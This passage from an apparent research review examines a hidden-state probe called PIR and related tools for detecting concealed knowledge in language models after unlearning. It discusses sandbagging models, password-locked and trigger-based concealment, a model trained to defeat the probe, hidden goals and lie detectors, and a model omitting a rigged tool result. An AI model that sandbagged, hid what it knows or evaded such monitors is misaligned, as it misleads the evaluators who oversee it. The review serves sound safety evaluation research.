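The unknown-item baseline was 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) in the first run, 0.42 for cybersecurity in the second, and 0.35 for Qwen. So PIR gave little or no signal in the first two runs and in both Qwen models. Its results were very different on models that hide answers, including the circuit-broken one, where accuracy stayed at 0.90.

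The first result does not rule out some remaining recognition. After the same correction for lucky picks, the share of answers PIR recognised was about 77 percent before unlearning and 6 percent afterwards. The share after unlearning would be about 22 percent at the top of the interval, 0.49. The intervals in this run are about as wide as 100 questions would produce, so a larger test could make them considerably narrower.

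If Zephyr's baseline was also near 0.35, PIR still recognised roughly 17 percent of the answers after RMU and 25 percent after NPO. Dingeto calls the NPO result a partial drop. The RMU result looks partial too, since its interval starts at 0.39, above that assumed baseline.

The cybersecurity-only run was meant to show that the effect is specific to the targeted subject, but it did so only partly. Biology and chemistry stayed above all the baselines given earlier, but chemistry fell by 25 points even though the run did not target it. RMU may respond to vocabulary more than to particular facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Zephyr treated with RMU how to protect oneself from bacteria. Its answer began with washing hands and soon became nonsense. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the early version of the method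 also greatly lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security.

Dingeto says the Qwen and Zephyr models, which other people had put through unlearning, lost more knowledge than intended, so general damage may explain part of their drop. That leaves one training run as evidence that unlearning a subject removes the PIR signal on that subject and mostly preserves it on others.

### The stricter estimate and the missing control

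Choosing the layer on separate questions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.300, slightly below the matching baseline of 0.339. This stricter estimate may be too low, because when a signal is faint, noise can lead the procedure to choose a layer where it is even fainter. The accuracy at the best layer is therefore probably between 0.30 and 0.39. Dingeto also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and reports that the gap between recognition and baseline was within "a small margin of zero". He doesn't give the size of the margin. With about 100 questions, an accuracy near 0.3 is uncertain by about nine points either way.

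The positive control for this test scored 0.751, and Dingeto concludes that the probe still worked and the drop reflects "a genuine absence". But he doesn't say what the control measured. It may have used the same questions in the original model, scored by the stricter procedure. That would show that the questions and the probe are sound, but not that the hidden states were still readable after RMU altered them. Or it may have used other questions in the unlearned model, which would show that PIR still works there on text unaffected by RMU.

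The biology score of 0.68 in the cybersecurity-only run already shows the second of these. Neither control tests the key question of whether PIR can recognise a correct option in text that RMU has targeted.

A researcher could test this by putting the answer in the prompt. Suppose RMU had targeted Australian geography. The prompt could state that the capital is Canberra and then ask the question with its four options. The model would only need to match an option to that statement, without recalling the fact. If PIR still failed, its failure to find the answer on the ordinary question would be little evidence about what the weights store. If PIR succeeded, its failure on the ordinary question would be much better evidence that the model could no longer retrieve the fact.

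### Research that still finds forgotten material

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can stop giving an answer while its hidden states still encode it. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a table of numbers to score every next word. If the table maps some direction in the hidden state to zero, whatever the model encodes along that direction can't affect the output.

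They state this as two bounds:

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ × log(1 + N/τ²)

information in the output ≤ ε² × V

V is the variance of the sensitive signal along the direction. N also measures how widely the signal varies along the direction, and equals V if the signal follows a bell curve. τ² is the variance of the noise along the direction, and ε measures how strongly the output table responds to the direction. If N equals τ², the hidden state carries at least half a bit of information. If ε is zero, the output carries none, however large N is.

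The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning causes it. It is also weaker for simple facts than it might seem. When a signal takes only a few separate values, such as which of four cities is the capital, N is zero and the first bound guarantees nothing.

The experiments therefore matter more. For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder, a new copy of that output table, to produce the forgotten answers from the layer's hidden states. They trained it on 80 percent of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. Unlike PIR, which picks from given options, the decoder had to write out the answer.

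One question, from a set of BBC news articles, asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder applied to a layer slightly below the output gave the correct year, 2005. Across three sets of material, decoders usually recovered more than the models' answers revealed.

The results for RMU reversed on Zephyr and the WMDP biology questions. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2 percent, lower than NPO's 42.5 percent, which suggests more thorough forgetting. But when a language model graded the decoders' written answers, RMU leaked substantially more than NPO.

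Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report how well the same decoder does on a model that never saw the material, and these findings need that comparison. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the output table has over 100 million adjustable numbers, enough for the decoder to learn a good deal from the training questions themselves. One of the sets has 20 questions about each of 20 invented authors. If the questions were split into training and test sets without regard to author, a decoder could learn from 16 training questions that a writer is a Chilean poet, then use that on the four test questions about her. PIR's unknown-item baseline is meant to catch this kind of problem.

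Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, include such a comparison. They ask how well hidden states reveal whether a text belonged to the material to be forgotten. Some of that information is present only in the original model's hidden states, and they call it unlearned knowledge. The part that both the original and the unlearned model carry is residual knowledge:

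information in the original model = unlearned + residual

To estimate the residual part, they train one simple classifier on each model's final hidden states and require the two classifiers to make the same predictions. Whatever the pair can still predict under that constraint is information that both models share. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. For the invented authors, the results in bits were:

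| Model | NPO unlearned | NPO residual | RMU unlearned | RMU residual | Residual after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The last column shows results for models that never saw the forgotten material. Both unlearning methods left far more knowledge of it than these models had, though RMU left little in absolute terms.

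The amounts are only rough. The unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method, since the original model doesn't change. But for Llama, the total is 0.63 with gradient ascent, 0.74 with NPO and 0.89 with RMU.

Recognising that a text is about a forgotten author is also much easier than answering a question about her. A model could still recognise that "capital of Australia" belongs to the forgotten subject after losing the fact. PIR may still find no signal in that case, because it compares four options that all belong to the same question.

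### Do the results really conflict?

The studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest:

| | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama 8B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B |
| Unlearning | RMU, NPO | RMU, NPO and others | RMU, NPO and others |
| Material | WMDP | Invented authors, news, WMDP biology | Invented authors, news and books |
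| What the method reads | Which option is correct | The answer in words | Whether a text was to be forgotten |

Zephyr on WMDP biology is the only case where Dingeto and Reisizadeh's group used the same model, the same questions and both unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. It is also where PIR gave a signal. The two agree that something remains after unlearning in this case, and disagree mainly about which method leaves more.

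PIR's simple readout may explain part of the remaining disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. PIR uses one direction, an average, while a decoder can adjust the weights for every word in its vocabulary. However, the decoder is also linear, and trained linear probes have failed after unlearning too. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that a four-way linear probe, trained on half of the questions after the early version of RMU was applied, did only slightly better than guessing on the other half at every layer.

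The task may matter more than the number of weights. A multiple-choice probe works only if the correct option stands out at particular tokens. A decoder produces its answer one word at a time. Each new word goes back through the model's layers, which may help the model retrieve the rest.

RMU may also scramble the states that PIR reads. Łucki and colleagues found that, for a WMDP question in Zephyr, RMU made the hidden states at the last altered layer very similar to one another (cosine above 0.8) from the first hazardous term onwards, even though the words were different. In PIR's prompts the options come after the question, so a hazardous term in the question could affect all four option spans.

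Moving the spans towards a common point doesn't by itself change PIR's ranking. In the earlier two-number example, B scored 5.0 and D scored 3.5. If RMU moved all four spans 90 percent of the way to the same point, B's lead would shrink from 1.5 to 0.15, but B would still come first. Noise of about 1 in each score would then make the order nearly random. The later layers would also have to compute which option is correct from hidden states that barely differ.

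This could explain why RMU removes PIR's signal and circuit-breaking doesn't, if circuit-breaking leaves the differences between the options large enough for PIR to detect. Nobody has tested this directly, and it doesn't explain the drop under NPO, which has no term that scrambles anything. For the NPO version of Qwen, general damage is at least as plausible an explanation, and an evaluator could check for it by running PIR on unrelated questions in the same model.

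The researchers also mean different things by erasure. For Dingeto, an answer is erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if retraining would. Reisizadeh and colleagues require that a decoder can't recover it from the hidden states. Goel and colleagues compare the model with one retrained without the material. A model can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another, even when both are run correctly.

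Dingeto's definition doesn't depend on PIR, so an evaluator can first establish by prompting whether an answer is hidden or erased, then check whether PIR gives the same result. However, Dingeto doesn't report the results of such prompting for the unlearned models. He classifies them as erased because of the methods used on them. This matters because Łucki and colleagues recovered a large part of the lost accuracy in a public RMU version of Zephyr by changing only its input, which means the recovered answers were hidden by Dingeto's definition.

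### Knowledge that comes back

Brief retraining is a more severe test than prompting. It is most informative when the new training text doesn't contain the forgotten facts, because the model can't then be learning them afresh. Łucki and colleagues retrained their unlearned Zephyr models on ten such examples. Here are their results on WMDP biology, with PIR's alongside, in percent:

| | Original | After RMU | After NPO |
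|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Łucki and colleagues' hidden-state reading, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| PIR | 91 | 46 | 51 |
| Model's own answers after brief retraining | not applicable | 61.6 | 52.7 |

The hidden-state reading in the second row applies the model's own output table at each layer and compares the scores for the letters A to D. PIR's row is higher partly because it covers only questions that the original model reliably knew, so the rows aren't comparable.

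Within each row, though, both ways of reading hidden states make RMU look more thorough, but its effect was reversed more completely. After ten examples, the RMU model had regained nearly all of its original accuracy. Its weights still held most of the knowledge, even though the reading of 31.8 percent was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Łucki and colleagues trained their own NPO model, which may differ from the one Dingeto tested, so the comparison in the last column is less exact. But results on the invented authors show a similar pattern. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored how often a one-billion-parameter model's answers matched the true ones. The score fell from 26.7 before unlearning to 17.4 after RMU, then returned to 26.4 after brief retraining on some of the forgotten material. After NPO the score was 18.6, and retraining raised it only to 20.4. Goel and colleagues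 had found the least residual knowledge after RMU on the same kind of material.

Goel and colleagues also report that models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to restore. A high reading is therefore a useful warning, though a low one may not be much reassurance, as RMU shows.

Training a model to remove the readable traces of knowledge doesn't establish that the knowledge is erased either. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method trains a model until decoders on its hidden states fail. On the news articles, the method resisted retraining better than the alternatives. On the invented authors, it cut the score to 13.0, the lowest of any method, but retraining raised it to 20.4, the same as NPO's score after retraining. The model Dingeto trained to evade PIR is a more extreme case. It read as silent but still answered most questions correctly when given its trigger.

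Nobody can tell from a large model's weights whether a fact is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks small enough to make this possible. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs, and the researchers could find each combination in the weights. They then made the networks forget one combination.

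After gradient ascent, the weights that encoded the forgotten combination pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before (a cosine distance of at most 0.002, where 0 means no change). A very small adjustment had stopped the network from detecting the combination. Retraining only on other combinations brought the forgotten one back in 46 percent of cases. It came back in 83 percent of cases after a second forgetting method, which subtracts the weight changes that training on the combination would produce.

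Kodama and colleagues also measured how the weights moved during recovery from this second method. At least 91 percent of the average movement was back along the path the unlearning had taken, so the forgotten combination didn't return by random drift.

Training a new network to copy the old one, using only the material to be kept, had a different outcome. The new network's weights did not resemble the original encoding, and retraining it on other combinations never restored the forgotten one. These are toy networks, and the study covered neither RMU nor NPO, although NPO is closely related to gradient ascent. The results do show that two networks can fail on the same question when only one of them has lost the knowledge.

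### What a silent reading means

If PIR doesn't detect the answer to the Canberra question, the model may never have learned it. Unlearning may have removed the answer from the weights, or left it there and broken the steps that retrieve it. The hidden states may encode the answer in a form that PIR can't detect with a single direction. Or someone may have trained the model to defeat the probe.

Dingeto acknowledges that PIR can't tell erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had. An evaluator can often settle that question with an earlier checkpoint. Gemma had an accuracy of 0.85 before unlearning, so it once knew most of the answers, and the later drop shows that training changed something. But PIR's silent reading adds nothing to this evidence about the past, which comes from the earlier checkpoint.

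The comparison with the earlier copy doesn't show what happened to the weights. Dingeto is careful about this in places, writing that he does not claim the weights could never relearn the material. His phrase "a genuine absence" is too strong unless it refers only to the hidden states at the options. The evidence from Gemma and Qwen for that narrower claim is fairly good. After unlearning, PIR could no longer detect the correct option standing out from the others, although it could before unlearning and can in most of the models that merely hide their answers.

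A positive PIR result is more informative than a negative one. If PIR still picks out a fact well above the baseline and the text-only guess after a developer has tried to remove it, the unlearning has probably failed. A negative result rules out that kind of failure, but the weights may still hold the knowledge in a form PIR doesn't detect. Anyone claiming that theknowledge is gone from the weights has to try to recover it, and a failed attempt shows only that the methods they tried don't work.

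## What could an evaluator conclude from the test, and what else would be needed?

An evaluator with an answer key could use PIR to show that a model recognises many correct answers it doesn't give. That would be enough reason to stop treating a low score as reassuring. A flag on a single answer is much weaker evidence, and neither result shows why the model answered wrongly.

### What the test requires

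| Requirement | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Every reading | The developer, and anyone who can run an open model |
| Candidate answers | The comparison between options | Anyone with a multiple-choice test |
| Questions the model answers correctly in the honest condition | Fitting the recognition direction | Anyone with hidden states and an answer key |
| A checkpoint from before the concealment | The divergence detector | The developer, and the public for some open models |

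Outside testers often lack the first item. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) says that external auditors of unreleased models could generally only send prompts and read the replies. A developer could run PIR on an institute's questions and send back the scores, but the institute would have to trust the company it was checking.

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, argue that auditors need access to a model's weights. They gave models hidden instructions to feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes, and trained classifiers to detect these models from short stories the models wrote about other things. The classifiers sometimes worked on models with around eight billion parameters, but did no better than chance on Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. This was a very hard test because the stories didn't concern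 the hidden topic, whereas an auditor who suspects a particular topic can ask about it directly.

Evaluators can't use PIR on some tasks, even with full access. Dingeto says it doesn't cover open-ended reasoning with no list of possible answers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model has to work through a practice computer system until it finds a hidden piece of text. One of the two sandbaggers in the main contest run by Taylor and colleagues underperformed only on exercises like this. The coding evaluation on which GPT-6 Astra did worse also has no list of possible answers.

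An evaluator could write multiple-choice questions about the knowledge such a task requires. If the model recognised the answers, it would be less likely to have failed for lack of knowledge, though this wouldn't show that it could do the task.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and is concealing the right answer in 100 of those cases. A detector catches 80 percent of the concealed answers and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others:

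| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not known | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flags are right, or 37 percent. Most of the flags are false because the model has so many more unknown answers than concealed ones. If c is the share of wrong answers that are concealed, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

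share of flags that are right = (c × h) / (c × h + (1 − c) × f)

With the same detector, 84 percent of flags would be right if half the wrong answers were concealed, but only 5 percent would be right if 1 percent were. The evaluator doesn't know c, the share of wrong answers that are concealed, and finding it is much of the reason for running the test.

These invented rates also assume a better detector than PIR's. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these rates has an AUC of about 0.91. PIR's detector reached at most 0.892 at separating concealed answers from unknown ones, and it scored 0.718 on Dingeto's triggered sandbagger. At 0.718, it would catch only about 41 percent of concealed answers with the same false-alarm rate, and 23 percent of its flags would be right.

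Flags can still help an evaluator decide which answers to examine. In the first example, 80 of the 215 flagged answers are concealed, compared with about 22 in a random sample of 215 wrong answers. But a report that called all the flagged answers "concealed" would be wrong about 135 of them.

### Counting over many questions

Tests for dangerous knowledge usually come with an answer key, so the evaluator can do better by taking the questions the model got wrong and counting how often PIR picks the correct option.

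Over 20 independent questions, a model that knows none of the answers would pick about 6 correctly at the baseline rate of 0.30, and a model that knows them all would pick about 17 at a recognition accuracy of 0.85. If the evaluator requires at least 12 correct picks, the first model would pass about 0.5 percent of the time and the second would fail about 0.1 percent of the time.

Harder cases need more questions. PIR scored 0.63 on the more natural sandbagger, and at that score the same rule would catch the model about 70 percent of the time. With 60 questions and a threshold of 28, the evaluator would make either kind of error less than 1 percent of the time.

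The baseline has to be right. If clues in the wording raised the baseline from 0.30 to 0.40, a model that didn't know the answers would score at least 12 out of 20 almost 6 percent of the time, more than ten times as often as at 0.30.

The questions also have to be independent. Suppose the 20 questions form five groups of four, and PIR is always right or always wrong on a whole group because its questions depend on the same fact. PIR then reaches 12 correct answers if it gets at least three groups right by chance, which happens 16 percent of the time at a baseline of 0.30. Twenty questions about one laboratory technique may provide about as much evidence as five independent questions.

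A middling count of about 11 or 12 correct picks could come from a model that knew half of the 20 answers, or from one that knew them all but whose hidden states were harder to read. In either case, the model's test score understates what it knows, but the evaluator couldn't tell by how much.

### A mismatch is not a motive

If PIR picks Canberra and the model outputs "Sydney", the evaluator has found a mismatch. The cause could be training, an instruction in the prompt, an ordinary failure of recall or a preference for the position Sydney was in. Taylor and colleagues mention another accidental cause, in which a developer trains a model to stop refusing requests openly and it learns to underperform quietly instead.

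A mismatch can easily look like deceit, as a case from Anthropic shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one.

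The researchers examined the model's hidden states and traced which earlier computations had produced the answer. The model had apparently worked out 491 before it used the tool, then relied on its own result. Signs of deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead anyone.

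PIR does not show what led to an answer, but an evaluator can learn something about the cause by changing the prompt. The same questions could be asked once in a prompt that looks like a safety test and once in one that looks like ordinary use. If PIR picks the correct options in both but the model answers wrongly only in the first, the underperformance depends on the prompt looking like a test. That would be more worrying than ordinary forgetfulness, although a rule learned in training could produce it without any plan. Training records and the model's written reasoning might narrow down the cause further.

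A developer may be able to make the first safety decision before knowing why a model answered wrongly. If the model recognises most of the answers on a virology test, the developer shouldn't rely on the model being ignorant of virology.

A silent reading is a different matter, because a model trained against the readout can defeat it.

### What other tools provide

Several other methods address the same problem, but their outputs differ:

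| Method | What it outputs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PIR | The option a model recognises | Hidden states, candidate answers, known questions |
| Lie-detection probe | A score for whether the model believes a statement it made | Hidden states, many labelled true and false statements |
| Prefilled reply | Text that may contain the hidden knowledge | Control over the first words of the reply |
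| Weight noise | A change in test score | Weights, an answer key |
| Retraining | A change in test score | The ability to train the model, correct examples, an answer key |
| Description of hidden states | A passage of text | Hidden states, two additional trained models |

### Lie detectors

A lie detector tests whether a model believes something it has just said. As with PIR, a positive result doesn't establish a motive. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

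Researchers tested four detectors in June 2026. Two were probes on hidden states, one used output probabilities, and one was a separate language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

The first three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to hide something. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82 on those models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

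They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that the detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit. The strong hope is that the detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim, with at least 95 percent probability, that a model doesn't believe it has some goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach with current methods. An evaluator using PIR would also have to decide how much weight to put on it.

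Newer probes have done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something established earlier. They then tested whether the probes could distinguish a model's false denial of its hidden goal from an honest denial of a goal it didn't have. They used eight test models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others.

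Much of this information was also in the models' outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability of a reply admitting to a falsehood with that of a reply denying it. This simple method had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for one of their most elaborate probes.

The eighth model, a mathematics sandbagger, is the most relevant to PIR. It underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages, and denies this when asked. The AUC was only 0.63. After several further checks, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this hidden goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

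If they are right, a model can sandbag without representing that it is doing so, and a lie detector that relies on questions about sandbagging would have nothing to detect. PIR doesn't depend on this self-knowledge, because it tests whether the model recognises the answer to the question itself. But nobody appears to have tried PIR on this model, and it might fail if the model doesn't work out the solution to a problem it is going to get wrong.

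Another of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, and 2 percent when the user was on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" it has the goal only when the user is a business customer. An evaluator using any of these tools should therefore test a model in the setting where it might be hiding something.

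Lie-detection probes can also cover some of the open-ended work that PIR can't. In one set of simulated office tasks, the best probe detected when an agent was pursuing a secret side task with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But an agent that quietly does its work badly may never say anything false. Taylor and colleagues' first team included agent tasks partly because they expected deception probes to be less useful there.

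It is unclear whether this kind of detection gets easier as models grow. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much better on larger models than on the smallest ones. But *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a research update from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that sandbagging detectors based on hidden states and those based on outputs both got worse when the researchers moved from an eight-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers also used harder tasks for the larger model, so size may not have been the cause. PIR has no published results on models that large.

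### Getting the model to give the answer

A correct answer is the most convincing evidence that a model knows something, so an evaluator should try to get one before examining its hidden states.

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model tailored its advice to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and a third followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

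The most effective methods made the model continue text that already led up to the secret. For example, the researchers could begin its reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish. When the auditor had to work from direct questions about the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions. They did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

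Tools that read hidden states also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case the hidden states may not contain it. PIR might avoid this problem by putting the correct answer in the prompt, so that the model only has to recognise it, but someone has to think of the answer first.

A cruder method is to add noise, or small random changes, to a model's weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that this often raised the scores of sandbagging models. Noise should normally make a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise disrupted whatever was holding the score down. Password-locked models also improved, but only when the prompt lacked the password.

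A comparison by Niyigaba and colleagues in November 2026 was less encouraging. Noise raised one model's MMLU score from 27 to 56 percent when a prompt had told it to underperform, but slightly lowered another's. With noise, two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and two circuit-broken ones scored almost zero. The noise had presumably damaged these four models' ability to answer at all. An evaluator can therefore learn something from a higher score after adding noise, but almost nothing about what the model knows from a lower one.

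Retraining is more powerful. In Taylor and colleagues' main contest, the second team had to classify five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Without being able to train the models, it got only one right. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

The team then trained Cedar on a single correct example from a test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its mind. Later analysis showed that a single example could restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, but only if it came from the relevant test. Because this training also raised the scores of some harmless models, an increase doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging.

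Retraining can also fail. In Niyigaba and colleagues' comparison, ordinary retraining brought the two password-locked Mistral models to between 18 and 39 percent on average. Putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt worked better.

PIR and retraining would be more useful together, because each can help explain the other's result:

| PIR on the wrong answers, before retraining | Test score after retraining | Likely explanation |
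|---|---|---|
| Well above baseline | Rises | The model already had the knowledge and wasn't giving it |
| Well above baseline | Stays low | The model recognises the answers, but retraining didn't bring them out |
| At baseline | Rises | The weights held knowledge that PIR couldn't read, or the new examples taught it |
| At baseline | Stays low | The model probably doesn't know, though neither method can prove it |

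The pattern in the first row still doesn't establish sandbagging, since a harmless model that struggled with the answer format could produce it too. An evaluator might see the pattern in the third row after some kinds of unlearning.

### Descriptions of hidden states in words

PIR can only choose from a list of answers it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method doesn't need a list. They train one language model to describe a hidden state in text, and a second to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more of the hidden state's information the text must contain.

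This can provide evidence about causes, which PIR can't. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested when it hadn't said so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the researchers found signs of this in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. They caution that these percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

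The descriptions are less suitable for finding a hidden fact because they contain many false details and are more reliable about themes. A description might refer to historical records from the right Korean dynasty but name a source that the text never mentioned. For the Australian question, a description could correctly indicate that the model was processing capital cities but name the wrong one. An evaluator could take candidate answers from the descriptions and use PIR to compare them, but nobody appears to have tested this combination.

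### Has anyone used a recognition test in practice?

A search of research papers and the web in early December 2026 found no published evaluation in which a laboratory or government institute used a recognition test like PIR. The search didn't cover every developer's reports, so it could have missed one. Dingeto had introduced the method only about three months earlier.

Developers already use hidden states in related ways. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says its safety tests included, for the first time, tools for studying a model's internal workings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests, and another on experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, including on biology questions. A developer that can run such experiments has the hidden states PIR needs, and probably the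 earlier checkpoints too. It could add PIR to a multiple-choice biology test with little extra work.
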